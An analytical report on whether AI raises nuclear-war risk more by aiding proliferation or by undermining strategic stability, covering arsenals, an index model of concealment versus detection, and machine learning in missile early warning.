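# Nuclear Proliferation or Strategic Instability: Where AI Adds Most to the Risk of Nuclear War

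## Two ways AI could raise the risk of nuclear catastrophe

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Artificial intelligence (AI) could raise the danger from these weapons in two ways. It could contribute to proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new possessors, by helping a state or group that has none to get one. It could also make the states that already have them more likely to use them, by weakening strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to escalate in a crisis. Many nuclear specialists consider the second danger larger, while AI developers have mostly tested their models for the first. Comparing the two requires some knowledge of what it takes to build a bomb and how a government might come to fire one.

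### Fissile material

Building a nuclear weapon requires fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, so a producer has to raise that share in an enrichment plant, usually with gas centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside nuclear reactors, and a separate chemical plant then has to extract it from the spent fuel. Few countries can do either on any scale. A data appendix to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, lists significant enrichment plants in 14 states, though several of those plants are idle or of uncertain status. According to the same appendix, the world had about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2025, and Russia and the United States held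 more than nine-tenths of it.

Inspectors concentrate on fissile material because it is the part of a weapons programme they are most likely to detect. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that enrichment and plutonium separation give off detectable emissions or need large installations, whereas the final assembly of a weapon can be done in a small laboratory. They argue that undetected proliferation has been unlikely for much of the period since the Cold War because fissile material is hard to get and the plants that make it are visible. The supply of fissile material also limits the size of a small arsenal. Kristensen and Korda estimate that North Korea has assembled about 60 warheads and may have produced enough material for at least 90.

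The danger from AI on this route depends on uplift, which is how much more a person, group or state can do with AI than without it. A model that explains weapons physics to someone who has no uranium provides little uplift towards a bomb, but one that helps a government build or hide an enrichment plant might provide a lot.

### The present arsenals

The states on the second route already have the material and the weapons. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world held 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were retired Russian, American and French warheads. About 4,012 were deployed, meaning they were on missiles or at bases with operational forces.

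| State | Deployed | Usable stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 warheads in a year, though part of that rise reflects a revised estimate of Russia's forces. Outsiders are also getting less information about these arsenals. New START, the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic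 deployments, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

### Deterrence and the second strike

The prospect of retaliation is supposed to keep nuclear weapons unused. If each of two rivals could absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the other's cities, neither gains by attacking first. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. It depends on weapons that the enemy cannot find or cannot reach in time, chiefly missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all put missiles to sea early and defended the choice as stabilising, because a submarine is hard to attack by surprise. But Kristensen and Korda add that a submarine close to another state's coast is destabilising, because its missiles can hit targets there much sooner than missiles fired from another continent.

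The opposing idea is counterforce, an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. In the extreme case, it would leave the victim with nothing to retaliate with. Even without an attack, a government that suspects its forces have become vulnerable may build more of them, or may decide in a crisis to fire before it loses them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, says that one of the most destabilising things AI could bring about is a system that reliably locates submerged submarines or mobile launchers and so weakens a state's confidence that it could strike back.

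Some definitions of stability are broader than others. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses one with two parts: no incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and no incentive to enlarge a nuclear force. An incentive to use nuclear weapons first directly affects the chance of war. An arms race affects it indirectly, through the fears that larger or newer forces create in a rival.

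### From detection to launch

A state whose nuclear forces are vulnerable may adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Su and colleagues expect that fear of losing the ability to retaliate, including fear of a rival's AI, may push some states towards this policy. It keeps the missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but a leader must act on sensor data alone, before any explosion has confirmed the attack. The sensors can be wrong, as a Soviet false alarm in 1983 showed.

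Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and transmits orders. The first stage is early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect a missile attack and report it to leaders. An infrared satellite picks up a launch, and ground radars then look for the same missiles. Russia and the United States treat an attack as real only if two independent detection methods confirm it. The next stages are assessment and consultation, the leader's decision, and the transmission of an order to the crews. Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many more networks outside NC3 feed information into it.

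Under launch on warning, a leader has "mere minutes" to decide, according to Shanahan, and detection uses up some of them. Kristensen and Korda report a 2025 US Defense Department assessment that China's satellites can spot an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert reaches a command centre within three to four minutes. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards a posture akin to launch on warning, while China continues to affirm that it would never use nuclear weapons first. In other situations, Shanahan says, leaders might deliberate for days or weeks, and arguments about AI and haste are weaker in those cases.

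AI can enter this chain without any authority to fire. It may serve as decision support, software that sorts information or proposes options for a human who decides. Governments tend to reassure people by pointing to a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it goes ahead. The weak point is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Shanahan expects this bias to be worst when time is short and the situation is unclear.

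The extent of AI's use in NC3 is uncertain because every nuclear-armed state keeps these systems secret. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that machine learning now contributes to many of them, and assume it is used mainly for maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought it almost certain to enter neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems. These accounts are not fully consistent, but in both, AI is still some distance from the decision to launch, and most claims about its effect on that decision are forecasts.

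### Two literatures with opposite defaults

Nuclear scholars and AI developers have focused on different risks. Allison and Herzog observe that much of the scholarship on AI and nuclear risk deals with command and control, strategic stability and escalation, while relatively little systematic academic work examines whether large language models could help anyone acquire a bomb. This observation supports the case for their own article, which sets out to fill the gap. AI developers generally place nuclear weapons in a safety policy category called CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and they mainly test whether a model gives its user uplift towards making such a weapon.

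In 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published Geist and Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, an early and influential statement of the stability concern. The study drew on a series of workshops in which specialists in AI and in nuclear strategy imagined the nuclear forces of 2040. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, a lay account of the study, many of the AI specialists doubted that the technology would be good enough by then to play a significant part in nuclear decisions, because opponents could hack it or feed it misleading data. The strategists replied that AI could matter even if it worked poorly, because an adversary who believed it worked would respond accordingly. A few participants hoped that a reliable AI might some day hold leaders back from mistakes made under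 pressure.

The study examined two examples: AI that finds and tracks nuclear forces, and AI that serves as a trusted adviser in decisions about escalation. Both concern states that already have nuclear weapons. According to a summary reprinted by the trade site OODA Loop, the study concluded that AI could worsen the strain on strategic stability by 2040 "even with only modest rates of technical progress". In *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?*, published that spring in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Lohn and Geist (2018) made the related point that AI might make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon.

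The workshops took place before the general-purpose language models that developers test today, so participants could hardly have considered how such a model might help a would-be proliferator. The strategists' argument has held up better than the forecasts around it, because it depends far more on what a rival believes about a system than on what the system can do. But the argument only describes a mechanism, and the workshops did not produce any measurement of how often that mechanism would operate.

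Convenience probably explains part of both defaults. A developer can question its own model and grade the answers, but it cannot test AI's effect on a real missile crisis between two governments. Nuclear scholars inherited a theory of deterrence that has an obvious place for new ways to find submarines but not for chatbots. These habits are not evidence of which danger AI increases more.

### The claim to be tested

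In testable form, the specialists' view is that *over the next ten years, AI will add more to the expected harm from nuclear weapons by making the nine states that now have them more likely to use them than by helping any other state or group acquire one.* Expected harm is the probability of nuclear use multiplied by the number of people it would kill. What AI adds is the difference in expected harm between the world with AI and the same world without it.

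Some cases could fit either route. If AI helps a tenth state to build a bomb and that state later uses it, the harm belongs to the acquisition route, whatever prompted the decision to use it, because the state would not have had the bomb without AI. The growth of existing arsenals, which SIPRI calls vertical proliferation, belongs to the stability route. So does inadvertent escalation, a move towards nuclear use that the side causing it did not intend. The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan suggests how such escalation might begin. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) recounts that India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, and that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation.

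The claim is about the danger that AI adds, which is different from the total danger. Nine governments hold more than 9,700 usable warheads, which would pose a very large danger even without AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI raises the yearly chance of nuclear use by a present possessor from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, and triples the chance of use by a new possessor from 0.01 per cent to 0.03 per cent. AI has then added 0.1 of a percentage point on the stability route and 0.02 on the proliferation route, so it adds more risk on the stability route even though the proportional rise there is far smaller. If AI instead left the chance of use by a present possessor at 1 per cent, all of the added danger would come from proliferation, even though the present possessors would still be more than thirty times as likely to use a nuclear weapon as the newcomer. A full comparison would also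 have to include deaths per use, which may differ greatly between a single bomb and an exchange between large arsenals.

AI could also lower the risk on either route. Shanahan allows that AI might improve early warning and the monitoring of arms control agreements, and Allison and Herzog describe inspectors and intelligence agencies that already use it to look for hidden nuclear work. The comparison therefore has to be between AI's net effects on the two routes.

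## What AI adds to acquiring a nuclear weapon

A government or group that wants a nuclear weapon has to succeed at several kinds of work, and skill at one does not make up for failure at another. Bajema and Zarka (2025) divide the work into five stages: research and development, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery. Their report, *Revolution or Evolution?*, published by the non-governmental Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), is one of the few attempts to judge what AI contributes at each stage. They also consider biological and chemical weapons, and regard nuclear weapons as the hardest of the three to acquire.

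### From research to delivery

AI is most useful in research and development, where much of the work is reading, calculation and simulation. The basic science of nuclear weapons has long been public, and a language model can find and explain it quickly. Machine-learning software can also speed up simulations and help engineers compare designs, provided they have good data. But governments classify the important design details, so a model trained on public text has little to draw on and may produce plausible errors that users need expertise to notice. Many of the technical problems were also solved long ago, and experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed pointed out that most proliferators stick to proven methods because untested ones add risk.

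The acquisition stage covers source materials, specialised equipment and the infrastructure to use them. AI can search for suppliers, look for weak points in supply chains and write convincing false correspondence. But governments restrict trade in the most sensitive items, and a buyer who knows exactly what to order still has to find a willing seller and avoid attention.

The shortage of fissile material matters most at the production stage. Predictive software may help an enrichment or reprocessing plant run more efficiently by finding faults early, but the programme has to build the plant first. Bajema and Zarka write that AI "cannot produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium". The time that AI saves in other stages may therefore not bring the first weapon any closer. If a programme needs eight years to produce its material and three years to design a weapon, and does both at once, halving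 the design time would not change the finishing date.

Weaponisation turns the material into a working device. AI can improve modelling and quality control and, with robots, might automate some precise tasks. It does not supply tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill gained through practice that people cannot fully write down. Bajema and Zarka think AI may reduce the need for this skill but will not remove it in the near term. Allison and Herzog expect a larger effect, because a language model might guide less experienced staff through work that used to require specialists. Neither pair has evidence from a real weapons programme, so they still disagree about how much of the skill can be put into words.

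In the delivery stage, AI can improve the navigation, targeting and maintenance of missiles, though this does little for a state that has none. Bajema and Zarka also include early warning and operational planning in this stage, but these mostly concern the use of existing arsenals, so they belong to the stability route.

### "Efficiency, Not Accessibility"

Bajema and Zarka think AI will make some parts of a nuclear weapons programme more efficient without opening the field to many new entrants. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency funded their year-long study, which covered the following five to ten years. The project team reviewed the literature and conducted interviews, then surveyed specialists, and finally held a workshop where people from government, universities and industry discussed the findings and imagined near-term scenarios. The team relied on expert judgement because there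 are few historical cases of anyone using AI in a weapons programme.

The survey, summarised in an appendix, had about 150 questions across the three kinds of weapon, some with rating scales and some open-ended. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. Respondents could skip questions outside their field, and between 20 and 42 people answered each core nuclear question.

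Most respondents agreed that predictive AI could help design nuclear weapons if good data were available. They considered generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, a modest aid. They expected 3D printing and robotics to bring incremental gains in producing non-nuclear parts, but doubted that these tools would help much with the most specialised components. They thought AI might help optimise an enrichment plant, though scarce data and the complexity of the process would limit the benefit. Respondents broadly agreed that AI was "an accelerator, not an equaliser" for all three kinds of weapon.

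The study's appendix gives no percentages, so "most" could mean a narrow majority or near unanimity. Many respondents were also forecasting a technology they did not work on, and Bajema and Zarka warn that nuclear experts, whose own field changes slowly, may become complacent about AI. The study is good evidence that specialists in 2025 saw no revolution under way, but weaker evidence about what AI will be able to do in 2035.

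Bajema and Zarka write in the main text that AI does not significantly reduce the overall cost and risk of a nuclear weapons programme, but parts of their appendix are less reassuring. They are particularly concerned there about AI combined with 3D printing and robotics, which "could significantly reduce production barriers". It might also shorten a programme, shrink its physical footprint and help it avoid detection. These statements are compatible if the combination is still immature, as they seem to believe. They add that AI's role could expand dramatically if it gained control of capable robots or began to advance science on its own.

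### Why states gain more than small groups

A well-resourced state can build custom AI tools. It has computing power, specialists who can recognise a wrong answer, and perhaps classified data from earlier work. It can also test a design and pay for the plant that produces the fissile material. A small group would probably have to rely on public chatbots and commercial software. Many of Bajema and Zarka's experts thought that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers.

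A small group's greatest difficulty is still getting fissile material. It could hardly build an enrichment plant, so it would have to steal the material or get it from someone who had stolen it. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, accept that a non-state group might manage to build a crude device using information that is already public. If so, a chatbot's clearer explanation would add little.

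AI could also help a thief by assembling scattered public information about guarded sites. This was the main worry among the AI developers and nuclear security specialists who took part in discussions organised by Case Lackner and Kara in 2025. They expected AI to help more with choosing a target and planning than with the theft itself, since an attacker would probably still need physical access to the highest-risk sites. Some doubted that the newest models added much, because older software could also search through large amounts of data. This help is real, but good guarding can counter it, and it depends little on a model's knowledge of weapons physics.

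Bajema and Zarka expect AI to add little to weapon design in established nuclear powers, which have already refined their weapons, and they see more potential for it to help states that are starting out. How much it would help such a state depends largely on what the state already has. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that have complete knowledge of the fuel cycle but have not built a weapon. These states belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which they promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian plants. They already understand enrichment without AI's help. Their restraint depends largely on whether they want a weapon and what they think would happen if other governments caught them building one.

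### Hiding a programme and finding it

AI could matter a great deal to such a state if it made a secret programme harder to find. Allison and Herzog build their case on this possibility. In terms they borrow from the political scientist Vipin Narang, a state can *hedge* by developing its capabilities within the rules, *hide* a weapons programme, or *sprint* openly for a bomb. Strong detection favours hedging, but hiding becomes more attractive if a government believes that inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies would miss a secret plant.

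They worry that AI and 3D printing could let a weapons programme use fewer specialists, foreign suppliers and large buildings, and so leave fewer traces. Companies develop these tools for commercial reasons, so the tools will keep improving whether or not anyone wants them for a bomb. A model that gets better at mathematics, coding and engineering may also become more useful to a weapons programme.

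Allison and Herzog also report an objection from the political scientist Alexander Montgomery, who argues that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, just as complexity and weak institutions slowed earlier proliferators. Allison and Herzog reply that general-purpose AI is different because it is already widely used, so a government will find people at home who know how to work with it. They compare this with Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists formed the core of military drone operations. The example shows that civilian skills can move quickly into military work. But a racing drone is much more like a military drone than a chatbot is like an enrichment plant, so the comparison supports their point about design better than their point about production.

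AI also helps the people who look for secret programmes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out inspections under the NPT, is applying machine learning to remote monitoring and to reviewing images and video. The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, combining seismic readings with sound waves in air and water and traces of radioactive material. Intelligence agencies search trade, shipping and financial records for suspicious purchases. Commercial satellites now photograph much of the world daily, and thermal sensors may reveal the heat of a reactor or an enrichment plant. Software can sort through these images, though early attempts at automatic detection have struggled because states disguise their sites. The US National Academies webinar *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance,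 and Security by Design* extends the idea to new reactors, whose designers might use AI before construction begins to make the reactors easier to monitor.

Allison and Herzog doubt that detection will keep pace. Inspectors' powers and tools have tended to improve in bursts after a failure. The IAEA largely missed Iraq's extensive secret programme, and governments agreed on the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it, only after the programme was discovered in 1991. Analysis of trade data improved after the exposure of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. A promising algorithm can go unused for years while officials validate it and governments argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets.

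### The Relative Advantage Index

Allison and Herzog turn this race into a mathematical model. They define a Relative Advantage Index as

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

where P(t) is the ability of a proliferator to conceal a programme t years after 2025, and D(t) is the ability of other states and inspectors to detect it. When the index is negative, detection is ahead. They start P at 20 and D at 50, so the index begins at −30.

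Concealment follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off at 120 to represent physical limits on production. In the baseline, which they call Limited AI, the relevant technologies double in capability about every three years and language models level off at roughly the standard of a capable graduate student. The curve is

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−0.23t)).

Detection rises in steps, from 50 to 55 after three years and to 59 after seven. A detection curve then converts the index into the probability that someone discovers a secret attempt:

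Pr(detection) = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The minimum chance of discovery is 0.10, since even a very well-hidden programme might be found. The curve is steep around zero, where detection and concealment are equal. The chance of discovery is about 89 per cent if detection is five points ahead, but about 21 per cent if concealment is ahead by the same amount.

Allison and Herzog's model also assumes a rate of 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one somewhere in the world every twenty years, based on giving each of the ten capable states a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a programme in any year. They check this against the four secret efforts that have come to light since 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Leaving out Iraq and North Korea, whose programmes had begun earlier, gives two cases in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. This check counts only programmes that were discovered,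 so it provides little information about attempts that stayed hidden.

The expected number of undetected attempts is the attempt rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection at each moment, summed over ten years. In the baseline, concealment catches up with detection when P(t) reaches 55. This happens when 5e^(−0.23t) = 120/55 − 1 = 1.18, or t ≈ 6.27 years. The upgrade in year seven raises detection only to 59, which does not restore its lead because concealment has reached 60 by then.

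Because an attempt is very likely to be detected before the crossover and most attempts escape detection soon after it, a rough estimate can count only the years after the crossover. About 3.7 years of the decade remain at that point. With 0.05 attempts a year and a 90 per cent chance of escape, the estimate is 3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17 undetected attempts. Allison and Herzog's figure is also 0.17 per decade, which corresponds to a 16 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt.

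They then vary how fast AI improves. In their Disruptive AI case, capabilities double every 25 months, the interval between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models. In their Transformative AI case, capabilities double every seven months. The crossover comes after about 4.4 years in the Disruptive case and 1.1 years in the Transformative case, and the expected number of undetected attempts rises to 0.26 and 0.40, respectively.

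These figures assume a fixed attempt rate. In another set of runs, easier concealment leads more states to try, and the rate can rise to four times its starting value. Allison and Herzog also test a large, early investment in detection, which they call a "moonshot". It adds 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six and makes the detection curve steeper. The table gives their expected numbers of undetected attempts over ten years.

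| Scenario and doubling time | Fixed attempt rate | More states tempted | Better detection, fixed rate | Better detection, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI, 3 years | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI, 25 months | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI, 7 months | 0.40 | 1.44 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

The figure of 1.44 means a 76 per cent chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade. Better detection removes nearly all of the risk in the Limited case and about half in the Disruptive case, but barely changes the risk in the Transformative case if the attempt rate is fixed. Allison and Herzog conclude that under very fast progress, governments would have to restrict the spread of the enabling technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons.

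### How much the model can support

The two index values, 50 for the world's ability to detect a secret programme and 20 for the ability to conceal one, are assumptions, not measurements. Allison and Herzog are open about this and offer the model as a way to organise thinking, not as a prediction. The model also assumes that the seven-month doubling time of certain AI capabilities applies directly to the ability to hide a nuclear programme. But a language model might become twice as good at writing code while an enrichment plant remains about as hard to hide. If these capabilities do little to help concealment, the Transformative case exaggerates the danger, however fast AI improves.

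The starting point may err in the other direction. Allison and Herzog say they chose the slope of the detection curve to match an IAEA target of about 90 per cent detection. But their curve reaches 90 per cent when detection is only about five points ahead, and they start with detection 30 points ahead. This puts the present chance of discovery above 99.99 per cent, which is hard to accept after what happened in Iraq.

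With a fixed attempt rate, there would be 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 attempts over the decade. Even if concealment led throughout, the 10 per cent detection floor would leave at most 0.45 undetected. The Transformative result of 0.40 is already close to that limit. The jump to 1.44 therefore comes from the assumption that more governments would try once technology made concealment easier.

The direction of that assumption is reasonable, but little evidence supports its size. Allison and Herzog chose the fourfold maximum to represent two or three additional states starting programmes, and they say they based the values behind it on plausibility rather than precedent. They also write that the attempt rate doubles when concealment is about 45 points ahead, but under their printed formula it doubles at about 33. The same formula would raise the attempt rate by more than a third by the tenth year of the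 Limited case, yet the published total for that case hardly changes. The 1.44 is best read as an illustration of how much political decisions could matter. Bajema and Zarka, who don't use a model, similarly argue that better capabilities create a threat only if someone intends to use them, and that governments decide whether to seek nuclear weapons for many reasons besides feasibility.

The most encouraging result depends on the calculation stopping after ten years. In the Limited case with better detection, the expected number of undetected attempts falls to 0.003 because detection stays ahead of concealment for the whole decade. But at the end of year ten, concealment is at about 80 and detection at 82, and without another upgrade concealment would take the lead about four months later. The investment delays that by roughly four years, which is valuable, but does not prevent it.

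The published article has a sign error as well. Equation 2, the first version of the detection curve, has the opposite sign from equation 5, the version with the floor. As printed, equation 2 makes discovery more likely as concealment improves, so faster AI would reduce the danger. The published totals follow the direction of equation 5, so the error does not seem to have affected them. The article also overstates the benefit of raising the detection floor, which it recommends. Allison and Herzog write that raising the floor from 10 to 15 per cent would halve the total in the fastest cases, but under equation 5 this change lowers the maximum chance of escape from 90 to 85 per cent and cuts the total by only about 6 per cent. The recommendation may still be sensible even with this smaller benefit.

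Counting undetected attempts overstates the number of new weapons, because a programme can stay secret for ten years and still fail to produce enough fissile material or to turn it into a weapon. But the model assumes that discovery ends the danger, so the total leaves out states that continue after discovery, as North Korea did. It also leaves out states that rush openly to build a weapon.

The difference between scenarios is the useful measure of what AI adds. Moving from Limited to Transformative AI adds 0.23 undetected attempts per decade if the attempt rate stays fixed, and 1.27 if more states are tempted to try. The Limited case already includes capable language models, 3D printing and other technologies, so neither figure compares a world with AI to one without it. Both figures would also have to be reduced by the chance that an undetected attempt fails, which the model doesn't estimate.

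### Assessments from 2026

The Society for Risk Analysis gave the article a Best Paper award for 2025 (Herzog 2025, *CNS AI and Nuclear Proliferation Research Wins Best Paper 2025 Award*). Published replies to the model are hard to find, and there is little sign that anyone has recalculated it for the much stronger language models of 2026.

The *Research Update* (January 2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI developers, describes access to nuclear material, rather than dangerous knowledge, as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor. The Forum expects AI to accelerate existing threats more than it creates new ones. This agrees with Case Lackner and Kara but does not independently confirm their findings, because the Forum funded their workshops and drew its own findings from the same series. Its members also have an interest in the conclusion that the main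 obstacle lies outside their products. The Forum calls the findings preliminary and acknowledges that secrecy makes the risk hard for companies to assess. It considered sabotage and theft from civilian sites, but not the hidden state programmes that concern Allison and Herzog.

In September, Dmitry Stefanovich of the Russian Academy of Sciences' institute for world economy and international relations took a more alarmed view. Sputnik's *专家：人工智能可简化大规模杀伤性武器的制造过程* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency, quotes him as saying that AI could greatly simplify the production of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. He cited reports by the AI developer Anthropic of non-state organisations, and sometimes state ones, using AI to develop or improve weapons, missiles and drones. None of his examples involves fissile material, so they concern the stages where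 Bajema and Zarka already expected AI to help.

Stronger models could still overturn the 2025 verdict if they let a state produce fissile material with a much smaller plant, fewer skilled workers or fewer suspicious purchases. Any of these changes would ease the material bottleneck and make a weapons programme easier to hide.

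## How AI changes early warning of a nuclear attack

In a state that already has nuclear weapons, a false warning of attack could lead to a decision to fire within half an hour. AI can make false warnings rarer, but it can also make the remaining ones more convincing and cause separate sensors to err at the same time.

### From satellite to president

When an American satellite detects a launch, the data reaches the ground in less than a second, according to *Think fast*, an article from RTX, which builds part of the system. The data then appears on the screen of a Space Force operator, who sends out the warning. After a radar check, commanders judge whether the threat is real before they alert the president. Fox News estimates in *New Air Force technology aims to stop nuclear attacks faster* that an intercontinental missile takes about 20 to 30 minutes to arrive. In *Before the Warning Becomes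 a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) calls the present systems semi-automated because software detects and tracks possible launches, while people interpret what it finds.

Most of the tracks that reach operators are false. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, reports that Space Force personnel follow more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, which implies about five real launches a month. A false track is far short of a warning that the country is under attack, but someone has to examine it. Better satellites add to this work. John Stengel, a manager at the defence company Northrop Grumman, told the military technology news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

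Northrop has developed machine-learning software for the Space Force to sort these tracks. It compares dozens of features, such as speed and altitude, with those of past events. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it removed 80 per cent of the false ones without discarding a real one, according to Sodders. At that rate, operators would still see about 240 false tracks for each real launch. Reim wrote in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the software would enter operational use in 2025, but there is no sign of a public announcement that it did.

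The evidence is better for a newer system, FORGE, which processes missile-warning data on the ground. Space Operations Command, which runs the Space Force's warning squadrons, announced that one of them had accepted a major delivery of FORGE on 23 September 2025. The contractor, SciTec (2025), claims to have put "AI/ML throughout the stack", meaning AI and machine learning at every level of the software. Space Systems Command, which bought the system, confirms SciTec's role in its own announcement but does not mention AI. Machine learning therefore probably contributes to live American missile warning already, but the public evidence comes from the company selling the system and gives few details.

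The Pentagon wants AI that combines satellite images, radar, video and classified intelligence into a single picture of missile threats. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with a deadline of 24 September 2026, requires the software to display results within five seconds and attach a confidence score to each alert. The alerts may go to human analysts or straight into automated systems. The request does not describe the tool as part of nuclear command, and Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) connects it with missile defence, where crews must quickly decide how to use scarce interceptors. But the tool would use much the same kinds of data as nuclear warning, so its output could easily reach the people who assess a nuclear attack.

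*Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop that the Federation of American Scientists held with 30 specialists on 27 February 2025, funded by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. It reports that the United States already uses "classic AI" to combine data from several command centres for early warning. Classic AI means rules that programmers wrote, whereas machine learning derives its own rules from examples. Herbert Lin, a Stanford specialist in cyber policy, nevertheless writes that nobody outside government knows how any nation uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command (Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*). The distinction between the two kinds of AI partly reconciles these claims, since governments may well use old rule-based software for warning without disclosing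 anything about newer models.

Workshop participants classed early warning as a low-stakes use of AI. That is reasonable for simple rules whose behaviour engineers can trace, but harder to accept for a learned model. The participants also thought AI was safest where people have time to check its output, and a missile warning leaves very little time for that.

### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new Oko satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to report an attack. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) recounts that he thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, and that he knew the system was relatively untested. Radar had not confirmed the launches. He correctly judged the alarm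 false. Sunlight on clouds had triggered it.

It is less certain that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. His superiors would still have had to believe the report, and Soviet leaders would have had to fire based on a satellite warning, when their planners had organised Soviet forces mainly to absorb an attack and then retaliate.

Petrov's case shows that a warning system can report an attack with apparent confidence for a reason its designers did not foresee, and that someone with knowledge from outside the sensors can catch the error. It does not show that people are generally better judges than machines. A more trusting officer might have passed the alarm on, and Petrov's argument about the number of missiles could have misled him if the United States had begun with a small strike on Soviet command posts. We can also learn little from the case about machine learning in particular, because modern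 software could learn from examples of sunlight on clouds, and a programmer could write Petrov's rule about small attacks into it.

Petrov distrusted Oko partly because it was new. An officer who had watched a system work well for twenty years might find it much harder to overrule, especially given automation bias.

### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Machine learning needs examples, and tests, space rockets and conventional wars provide plenty of single missile launches. But no country has ever come under nuclear missile attack, so there are no recordings of hundreds of warheads approaching, or of the data that damaged satellites and jammed radars would produce at the same time. Developers have to use simulations instead, and the Defense Innovation Unit counts the ability to produce or use such synthetic data in a bidder's favour. Simulated attacks depend on their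 designers' guesses about how an enemy would behave, so a model that detects 99 per cent of them might still miss a real attack that differs from those guesses.

Messmer, who works at Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, points to a similar shortage of data from nuclear crises. In a crisis, states may move missiles, send submarines to sea and put bombers on alert, so the sensors would record activity that is rare in peacetime. Engineers call this mismatch between training and use "distribution shift". A person may notice that a signal is strange and stop to think, but a program that can only answer "missile" or "not a missile" will normally choose one, sometimes with high confidence. New weapons cause the same problem. Stengel said that when countries change their missiles, Northrop has to add them to the training scenarios, so the software may have had the least training on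 an enemy's newest missile.

Even the available data may be weaker evidence than they seem. Sodders does not say how many of the 100,000 tracks in the software trial were real launches. If the proportion was the same as in everyday data, about one in 1,200, the trial included roughly 83 launches. Even if the program detected all 83, it could still miss up to about 3.5 per cent of launches, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

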